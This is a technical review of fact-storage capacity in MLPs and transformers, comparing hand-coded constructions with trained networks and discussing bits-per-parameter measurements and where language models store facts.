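The July 2026 study also set a challenge to write down weights for this task, without using gradient descent, that store as many facts as trained weights do. Its own attempt assigns several hidden units to each label and chooses the input weights so that all of these units are exactly zero after the ReLU for every fact with that label. When a unit is active, it lowers the scores of the labels it belongs to. The right label therefore scores exactly zero, and a wrong label scores below zero as long as at least one of its units is active.

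The earlier facts about Ana and Ben show how this works. Let the first Paris unit have weights of −1 for "Ana" and "works" and +1 for "Ben" and "born", and let the second have the opposite weights. The first Tokyo unit has −1 for "Ana" and "born" and +1 for "Ben" and "works", and the second again has the opposite weights. After the ReLU, the units have these values:

| Fact | Paris unit 1 | Paris unit 2 | Tokyo unit 1 | Tokyo unit 2 |
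|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, born: Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ana, works: Tokyo | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, born: Tokyo | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, works: Paris | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both Paris units are inactive for the two Paris facts, and one of them is active for each Tokyo fact. A single Paris unit would not be enough to tell the two cities apart, because each one is also inactive for one of the Tokyo facts.

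With many labels, there are too few hidden units for each label to have its own. Labels therefore share units, but the assignment keeps the overlap between any two labels small. For each unit, the procedure is then:

1. List all facts whose labels use the unit.
2. Give a weight of −1 to the most frequent first tokens in the list, and do the same for the second tokens.
3. If neither token of a listed fact has a weight of −1, give both tokens a weight of 0.
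4. Give all remaining tokens a weight of +1.

Every listed fact now has a total of zero or less, so the unit is inactive for it. The +1 weights make the unit active for as many other pairs as possible. A search over the number of units per label and the share of tokens that get −1 in step 2 finds the best version.

When only 90% accuracy was required, the number of facts stored grew almost as fast in the hand-coded networks as in the trained ones. The fitted exponents in d were 1.93 for the hand-coded networks and 1.97 for the trained ones, where an exponent of 2 means growth in proportion to the parameter count. But the trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts. At 100% accuracy, the hand-coded networks fell further behind as the networks grew, and in one comparison the trained network stored about 27 times as many facts.

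A short calculation suggests why perfect accuracy is so much harder for this design. Suppose each label has S units, and each unit that doesn't belong to the right label is active with probability p. A given wrong label ties with the right one when all its units are inactive, which has a probability of about (1 − p)^S. The expected number of ties per fact has to be about 0.1 for 90% accuracy and below 1/F for 100% accuracy, where F is the number of facts. With 64 labels and 10,000 facts, 100% accuracy takes about twice as many units per label as 90%, so each unit has to be inactive for twice as many facts.

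The experimenters also kept the hand-coded input weights and trained only the output weights, which is a linear classification problem. This reduced the gap to fully trained networks to a factor of about 3.5 at both accuracy levels. The fixed output weights therefore account for a factor of about 2.8 at 90% accuracy and nearly 8 in the comparison at 100%. Trained output weights can give some units more importance than others, while the hand-coded ones only check whether all of a label's units are silent.

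Three-valued input weights make part of the remaining gap unavoidable. A network with 32 tokens per position and 16 hidden units has 1,024 such weights, which can hold at most about 1,620 bits. The output weights don't depend on which pair has which label, so they add no capacity. At 4 bits per fact, the counting bound is about 400 facts at full accuracy, half as many as the trained network learned.

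Trained networks also work differently from hand-coded ones. When they stored as few facts as the hand-coded networks, their input weights formed three clusters, one around zero and one on either side. At full capacity, the weights were much more spread out. Trained networks seemed to identify facts by which units were active, not by which were silent. In preliminary tests on this task, Dugan and colleagues' gated construction did better than both the hand-coded and half-trained versions, but still much worse than trained networks. Its weights look even less like trained ones than those of the other two versions do.

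### Storing every pair in one wide layer

A much simpler design stores a label for every possible pair if the hidden layer has V + 1 units, where V is the number of possible tokens in each position. The labels are numbered from 1 to M.

1. Give each first token its own hidden unit. The token has a weight of 0 to this unit and a large negative weight to all the others, which switches them off.
2. For each pair (s, t), set the weight from the second token t to the unit of the first token s to the number of the pair's label.
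3. Make the last unit output 1 for every input.

For the pair (s, t), only two units are active. One outputs 1, and the other outputs h, the correct label's number. Each label j gets the score 2jh − j². This equals h² − (h − j)², so it is highest when j = h. For example, if h = 5, labels 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24.

With 32 tokens per position and 16 labels, this network has 33 hidden units and 2,640 weights. It stores all 1,024 pairs, or 1.55 bits per weight. With 1,000 tokens per position and 1,000 labels, it would store a million facts in about three million weights, or 3.3 bits per weight, more than any trained network in the table above.

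It does this by storing a whole label in a single weight and passing it on as the exact size of one activation. An error of more than 0.5 in that activation changes the answer, so more labels require higher relative precision. With 50,000 labels, the design as written would fail in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because the highest scores would be around 2.5 billion, where representable numbers are 256 apart, and the right label's score would be only 1 higher than the next. The deep networks of Vardi and colleagues also save parameters by storing more bits in each one, and they store many more bits per parameter than this design does.

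A narrower layer can use the same design for only some of the first tokens. With 16 units, it can store all 32 pairs for each of 15 first tokens, or 480 facts. This exceeds the counting bound for three-valued weights, but every fact must begin with one of those 15 tokens, whereas the experiments drew pairs at random.

### What a network can store and what training finds

One result in the July 2026 study clearly separates trained networks from hand-built ones. Trained networks with a ReLU MLP and normalization, but no biases and no connection bypassing the MLP, did hardly better than networks without an MLP. The reader who re-ran the experiments found that these ReLU networks learned at most 504 facts, compared with 832 when normalization was off.

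This difference arises because gradient descent failed to find weights that the normalized network could have used, not because the network lacked capacity. Normalization multiplies each vector by a positive number, and a ReLU's output scales by the same factor as its input. Without biases or a bypass, every score is multiplied by that same factor, so the same label still scores highest. The reader confirmed this by copying the weights of a network that had learned 672 facts without normalization into the normalized network, which then also answered all 672 correctly.

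A likely cause is that training loses some facts entirely. If every hidden unit outputs zero for a fact, the MLP does too, and the fact no longer contributes to the gradient, so training cannot correct it. Adding a bias after the hidden layer raised the maximum from 504 to all 1,024 pairs. The bias also changes what the network can represent, but at 2.6 bits each, its 16 parameters would account for only about 10 more facts. But zero outputs can't be the full explanation, because networks without normalization can lose facts in the same way.

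Other comparisons in the study support the same conclusion. Networks with uniform attention learned 8% to 39% more facts than networks with learned attention, even though the latter can do everything the former can by learning to weight all tokens equally. Adding biases to the MLP lowered the number of learned facts by up to 5% in a few cases, although it can't reduce capacity because training could leave the biases at zero. The differences between activation functions could also come from training, so GELU's small advantage over ReLU isn't evidence that it has a higher capacity.

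Liu found similar limits in other networks. With a second hidden layer of the same width, the number of stored bits grew only in proportion to the width, although the parameter count grew with its square. Madden's results suggest that such networks can represent a number of labels proportional to the square of the width, so training probably left much of their capacity unused.

A single unit that computes sin(wx) can separate any number of suitably spaced points into any two groups if w is precise enough, so its capacity is unlimited in principle. In Liu's experiments, raising the frequency increased the number of stored bits until training became unstable.

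Training provably succeeds for some simple models. Nichani and colleagues showed that gradient descent, taken in very small steps, brings the loss of a single attention layer without softmax as close to zero as desired. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns which answers go with each relation and only later which answer belongs to each subject. Between these stages, it might answer a question about France's capital with another country's capital.

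In their experiment with 8 possible answers per relation, the loss stayed near log 8 for a while before falling to zero. A capacity test that stops training during such a plateau would underestimate what the network can learn. The proof assumes orthogonal embeddings, which cause no cross-talk, so it doesn't apply to networks near their capacity.

Some responses to the July 2026 challenge did better than the original hand-coded network. One researcher derived a formula for bilinear layers from the conditions that hold at the end of training. Unlike in an outer-product memory, each fact's contribution depends on the other facts, so adding a fact changes every contribution. The researcher described the formula as essentially gradient descent in another form and could not adapt it to ReLU layers.

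One of the original experimenters then reported that AI agents had found hand-coded ReLU networks that stored about as many facts as trained ones, and sometimes slightly more. The constructions were then still unpublished. If the agents' networks do store more, gradient descent does not reach full capacity even in these small ReLU networks. The agents' next task was to find constructions whose weights and activations also resemble those of trained networks.

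## What trained language models store, and whether gating matters

A language model has many MLPs with attention layers between them, learns its embeddings along with its other weights, and is trained on facts written as sentences rather than as vectors. This makes it hard to say how much any one layer stores, so researchers usually measure how many bits the whole model has stored and divide by its total number of parameters.

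### Two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person has a random name and five random attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determines a sixth attribute, the city where the person works. A program writes each attribute into one of 50 sentence templates and shuffles the sentences, so a person can appear 1,000 times in training with almost no repeated text.

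Because everything is random, the information in each biography is known exactly. There are 160 million possible names, which makes 27.3 bits, and the attributes and pronoun carry another 47.6. The number of bits stored per person is

(27.3 − name loss) + (47.6 − value loss),

where each loss is the model's cross-entropy in bits, summed over the tokens of the name or of the attributes. The other words in the templates don't count. Even a perfect model can't know whose biography comes next, so with a million people the name loss is at least log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. That leaves about 7 bits for the name and 55 bits per person in total. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, averaged over random datasets, the weights must contain at least the number of bits that this formula gives, apart from lower-order terms. Like the average-case bound of Nichani and colleagues, this covers models that make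 mistakes.

The models used the GPT-2 architecture with a newer method of encoding word positions, and had 1 million to 500 million parameters. The datasets covered 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models that had to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly everything, so storing facts about a million people takes about 30 million parameters. Depth and width made little difference, although models with a single layer did slightly worse.

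Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each barely reduced capacity, so these models use about a quarter of the space available in 8-bit weights. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The figure of 2 bits comes from training with 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text described other people, who rarely appeared more than once, a model given 100 exposures to the useful facts stored about one-twentieth as much useful information as it did without that extra text. Putting a special token at the start of the useful text raised this to half. A model trained on ordinary web text may therefore store much less than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter.

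### Gated and ungated MLPs at equal size

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the test with the LLaMA architecture, whose MLPs are gated. GPT-2 and LLaMA both have 8d² parameters in each MLP and 4d² in each attention layer, so the comparison is fair in size. After 1,000 exposures, both architectures stored about 2 bits per parameter. (LLaMA models below 10 million parameters did slightly worse, but sharing one embedding table between input and output fixed this.)

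After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as LLaMA, even among large models. To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li changed LLaMA back towards GPT-2 one component at a time. In large models, replacing the gated MLP with an ordinary one removed the difference. Changing the activation function or adding biases to the normalization layers had no noticeable effect. They gave the gated models the best of three learning rates and the ungated ones a single fixed rate, so poor tuning of the gated models is unlikely to explain the result.

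The gap between gated and ungated models closes by 1,000 exposures, so it reflects slower training rather than lower capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li also found gated models less stable to train. With one common 16-bit number format, training sometimes failed for LLaMA models below 100 million parameters, while GPT-2 models trained without trouble up to a billion. There could still be a small difference in capacity in either direction, because the peaks for GPT-2 alone range from 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter.

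Slower learning still matters for facts that rarely appear in the training data. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, a factor of 1.3 could mean 70% accuracy instead of 90%.

In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu (2025) recovered some of the loss without removing the gate. He added "Canon layers", which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it and increase the parameter count by less than half a percent. After 100 exposures, they raised the storage of gated models by 10–15%, a third to a half of the 30% increase needed to make up a factor of 1.3. Such a large gain from so few added parameters also suggests that the gated models had unused capacity. Removing the gate would restore the storage too, but Allen-Zhu found that this made the models worse at reasoning.

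*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that larger transformers need fewer presentations to memorise a random binary sequence, and that practice on random sequences makes them faster at memorising new ones. A test with a small, fixed number of exposures therefore measures a mixture of capacity and learning speed.

Comparisons of language-modelling loss tend to favour gates. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared Swish-gated MLPs with ungated squared-ReLU MLPs in models of up to 30 billion parameters, using equal parameter counts and equal computation. The gated models had lower training loss, and the gap grew with scale to reach 1%, but they ran up to 5% slower. This is consistent with the biography results, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which doesn't depend on recalling a rare fact.

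None of these experiments includes a bilinear layer. The evidence on how many facts bilinear layers store still comes from tests on single layers, such as those of Garcia and colleagues.

### Shrinking and removing the MLPs

Allen-Zhu and Li also shrank the MLPs of GPT-2 to a quarter of their size and, in another version, removed them. After 1,000 exposures, both versions still stored about 2 bits per parameter.

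The result shows that a parameter in an attention layer can store about as much as one in an MLP. It doesn't show that the MLPs had stored nothing, because the smaller models store fewer facts in total. Shrinking the MLPs reduces each layer from 12d² parameters to 6d², which halves the number of facts if the number of facts per parameter stays constant. Removing the MLPs leaves 4d² parameters per layer, and so a third of the facts.

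MLPs helped the models learn faster. After 100 exposures, models without MLPs stored less than two-thirds as many bits per parameter as the full models, while models with quarter-size MLPs did about as well as the full ones.

Parameters can store facts without being active for every input. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only one or a few of many small MLPs, called experts. A version of GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer used only about one-eleventh of its parameters for each token, yet the ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter.

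### Why random strings give 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity on data with no structure. They trained GPT-2 models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. The amount memorised is the total information in the dataset minus the bits needed to encode it with the model's help. This amount rises as the dataset grows and then levels off, and Morris and colleagues take its maximum as the model's capacity.

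The estimated capacity is about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across models with different depths and widths, it ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 and averaged 3.51. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average to 3.83, so doubling the size of each weight increased storage by only 9%.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculated their figure of 2 bits per parameter from the losses, and used quantization only to check how robust the storage was. Morris and colleagues describe their own figure as slightly larger, and incorrectly say that the 2 bits came from quantization. Both teams turn log-probabilities into bits in much the same way, so the difference between their figures must come from what the models learned and how long they trained.

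Unlike a model trained on random strings, a biography model also has to learn English sentences and recognise each attribute in 50 different wordings, which takes up parameters but doesn't count towards the bits stored. The facts it stores are also more useful, because after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could answer most questions about the other half. A model trained on random strings only has to continue a string from its exact beginning.

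The training times also differ greatly. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step. A model with a million parameters is full after about 5,100 strings, and it would see each string in a dataset of that size about 400,000 times. In runs with 4 million and 8 million strings, the model could see each string only about 500 and 250 times, which lowered the memorised amount to about 82% and 55% of the usual plateau.

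| Data | Exposures per item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 100 | 1 |
| Biographies | 1,000 | 2 |
| Random strings | up to hundreds of thousands | 3.5–3.6 |

Neither team separated these influences, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The constant can also be much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels, in 96 training runs with models of six widths. Storage again grew about linearly with the parameter count, but at only 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two better-known results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. That range is too narrow to reflect how much the figure depends on the task and the training.

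### Comparison with a linear memory

The best single matrix stores about 0.72 bits per parameter, so it is tempting to conclude that nonlinear layers nearly triple the capacity. But the models without MLPs also stored about 2 bits per parameter, and they had no hidden layers. (Attention and normalization are nonlinear too, so those models weren't linear memories either.)

The two kinds of figure are also measured differently. The matrix must rank the right answer first for every fact, while a language model gets partial credit whenever it raises the right answer's probability. Liu's linear model stored about 1 bit per parameter when scored with partial credit. A language model also has several layers, so the early ones can compute better keys for the later ones.

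The most important difference is that a language model can train its embeddings. The figure of 0.72 bits assumes random embeddings, chosen independently of the facts. If we could choose the embeddings, we could give each country a different unit vector and give its capital the same one. The identity matrix would then retrieve every capital, because a unit vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other unit vector. This works for any number of countries, even in two dimensions if the numbers are precise enough. The matrix contains no information about the facts, which are all in the embeddings.

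### A construction that stores facts in the subject embeddings

This trick doesn't work with several relations, because a subject's vector can't equal the vectors of several different answers. But if no two relations share an answer, we can set each answer's embedding to the sum of its subject's and relation's vectors, so that Paris becomes "France" plus "capital". An attention layer that adds the vectors of the question's two words then produces the answer directly.

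Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, solve the harder case, in which all relations draw on the same answers. There are S subjects and R relations, and each relation is a random one-to-one map from the subjects to a common set of S answers. Their theorem states that a one-layer transformer can store all SR facts with embeddings of dimension

d = 6R log₂ S + 1

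and an MLP whose width is of order R log S. (This MLP has two hidden layers instead of one.) For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, d is 1,153.

The construction works as follows:

1. Give each answer a code of 6 log₂ S entries, each +1 or −1. Random codes can be chosen so that any two have an inner product of at most 4.5 log₂ S, while a code's inner product with itself is 6 log₂ S.
2. Make each subject's embedding a stack of R blocks, where block r is the code of its answer for relation r. The last entry is 0.
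3. Give relation j an embedding with zeros everywhere except the last entry, which is j.
4. Let the attention layer add the two embeddings. The MLP then receives the subject's whole stack together with the number j.
5. For each block r, let the first hidden layer compute 2|j − r| from two ReLU units. This is 0 for the right block and at least 2 for every other block.
6. Replace each entry v in block r with ReLU(v − 2|j − r|) − ReLU(−v − 2|j − r|), and add up the blocks.

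In the right block, step 6 returns v unchanged. In every other block, it subtracts at least 2 from a number that is at most 1, so both ReLUs output zero. The sum is the code of the right answer.

For example, let Paris have the code (1, −1) and Tokyo the code (1, 1). Ana was born in Paris and works in Tokyo, so her embedding is (1, −1, 1, 1, 0). If "works in" is relation 2, the MLP receives (1, −1, 1, 1, 2). It erases the first block and returns (1, 1), which is Tokyo. Ben was born in Tokyo and works in Paris, so his embedding is (1, 1, 1, −1, 0), and the same MLP returns Paris. The birthplaces and workplaces of Ana and Ben are the four exclusive-or facts that no matrix can store when the embeddings are fixed.

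The nonlinearity selects one answer from a list. The MLP's weights depend on the number of relations and the length of the codes but not on the facts, so the same MLP would work for any other set of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version without an MLP, in which each relation has an attention head that copies the matching block.

### Whether training finds this solution

Ravfogel and colleagues used gradient descent to train one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. The MLPs were ungated, with a width of 4d and GELU activations. As a control, they froze the subject embeddings at random values and trained the rest of the network. With 16 relations, the network with trained embeddings learned every fact at d = 128, while the one with frozen embeddings needed d = 512.

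They then fixed the number of relations at 8, increased the number of subjects S from 128 to 32,768, and searched for the smallest d that gave 95% accuracy. With trained embeddings, d grew like log S. With frozen embeddings, d grew roughly in proportion to S when the MLP width m was fixed at 64, and like √S when m was 4d. We would expect both frozen results if an MLP stores a number of facts proportional to md, as in the experiments of Nichani and colleagues.

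The researchers ran several tests to find where the facts were stored. In the first, they fitted a linear map for each relation to predict the answer's vector from the subject's embedding, then tested it on subjects left out of the fit. These maps worked almost perfectly whenever the network was large enough. With frozen embeddings they did no better than chance, which was inevitable because those embeddings were random and contained no information about the answers.

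In the second, counterfactual test, Ravfogel and colleagues used the fitted maps to make the smallest change to a subject's vector that should replace the network's answer for one relation, such as Ana's birthplace. The network generally gave the new answer for that relation and kept its old answers for the others. The change had to leave out the directions in which the fitted maps were weakest, because these mainly added noise.

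The third test used new facts and kept the trained network frozen. Each new subject embedding was calculated from the fitted maps, without further training, to encode the new answers. The frozen MLP correctly answered a substantial share of questions about facts it had never seen in training. An MLP that stored the old facts as key–value pairs should have done no better than chance, and the control network did score near chance.

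Networks that were too small tended to answer with a fact about the right subject but the wrong relation, such as Ana's birthplace when asked where she works. At d = 48, the network answered 59% of the questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were of this kind. The share was 39% in a network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, and would be 0.4% if wrong answers were random.

These tests show fairly clearly that the trained MLP works mainly as a selector. It may still contain some facts, since the transfer to new facts was not perfect.

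### The parameter count with embeddings included

The theorem's logarithmic growth applies to the embedding dimension and the MLP's width, but each subject still needs its own embedding, so the table of subject embeddings has about 6SR log₂ S entries. With F = SR facts and M = S values, this is proportional to F log M, the same growth as in the counting bound. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the total parameter count is similar to that of earlier constructions. For 4,096 subjects, the construction uses 72 signs per fact, while a fact carries at most 12 bits.

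The 16 one-to-one maps in the experiment contain about 692,000 bits. The table below compares this with the number of weights, excluding the attention layer, the relation vectors and any biases.

| | Trained embeddings, d = 64 | Trained embeddings, d = 128 | Frozen embeddings, d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MLP weights | 32,768 | 131,072 | 2,097,152 |
| Trained embedding weights | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |
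| Bits per MLP weight | 21 | 5.3 | 0.33 |
| Bits per trained weight | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |

(The network with frozen subject embeddings still trained a separate output table, which is why the last column has trained embedding weights.)

If we credited all the facts to the MLP, the smallest network would store 21 bits per MLP weight, far more than any measurement on a language model has found. Counting all trained weights gives an ordinary 1.2 bits per weight. The network with frozen embeddings seems much less efficient, but part of that gap arises because the main experiment tried no dimension between 256 and 512.

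The results of Morris and colleagues contain a similar case. Their smallest model has about 80,400 parameters, of which 65,536 are token embeddings. With 16-bit weights, it stored about 316,000 bits. The remaining 14,800 or so parameters could hold at most 237,000 bits, even if they used all 16 bits of every weight, so the token embeddings must have held at least 79,000 bits.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) directly challenge linear scaling in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They trained one-layer transformers on 45 to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures and an extensive search for good training settings. The smallest d that allowed perfect recall grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, so the number of parameters outside the embeddings grew as the square of the logarithm. They attribute the linear growth in earlier studies to short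 training and limited tuning.

Longer training does raise measured capacity, but at fixed precision the counting bound still requires some part of the model to grow nearly in proportion to the number of facts. In the experiments by Basareh and colleagues, that part is the embedding table, which they count separately and which gets a new row for every new subject or answer. Allen-Zhu and Li's embedding tables did not grow this way. Their biographies used only 3,275 different tokens, however many people there were, because different people share the pieces of their names. In an 88-million-parameter model, the token embeddings make up about 3% of the parameters. Even at 16 bits per number, they could hold only about 40 million of the 176 million bits that such a model stores at its peak.

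In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) trained transformers on a database of medical terms and also found that embedding size influenced capacity most, while extra layers helped little. In a standard transformer, a larger embedding dimension enlarges every other layer too, so this result doesn't show that the embeddings stored the facts.

### What this means for facts in MLPs

In a language model, a subject such as a person or a film usually spans several tokens, so no single input embedding can hold its facts. But the model's early layers can build a vector that does. To look for such vectors in five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the first token of the answer from the vector at the subject's last token. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer. A score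 of 1 would mean that the right token always came first. The best layer was usually in the second half of the network.

These maps show that the answers are present in the subject's vector, but not that the model uses them in this form. If it does, the facts must still be stored in earlier layers, because only the early MLPs and attention layers can turn the tokens of a name into a vector that contains the person's birthplace and occupation. Early MLPs might then look up facts, and later ones might select the relevant answer.

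Questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", require much more storage in the embeddings. To answer them in one pass, the selector design needs an embedding that holds the answers to every possible chain. With 16 relations, there are 256 chains of two steps and 65,536 of four. Ravfogel and colleagues describe an alternative, an MLP with a width of order SR that looks up each step like a conventional key–value memory. If the model writes out the intermediate answers, it can retrieve a new embedding at every step, and the small selector is enough again.

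Garcia and colleagues edited facts in a small transformer by replacing its MLP, while Ravfogel and colleagues changed facts by replacing the subject embeddings and keeping the MLP. Each experiment shows that the replaced part can hold the facts, but this kind of experiment can't by itself determine where a network stores them. That depends on which parts could change during training, so a number of facts per MLP parameter is meaningful only if the embeddings were fixed before anyone chose the facts.

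This also weakens one argument for the hand-built MLPs. Garcia et al. and Dugan et al. cite the constant number of bits per parameter in language models as evidence that fact storage grows at the optimal rate, and set out to explain this with MLPs. But the measurements cover whole models, and the models without MLPs reached about the same number of bits per parameter. The measurements therefore don't show how many of a language model's facts its MLPs store, even though the constructions show that MLPs can store facts at nearly the optimal rate.
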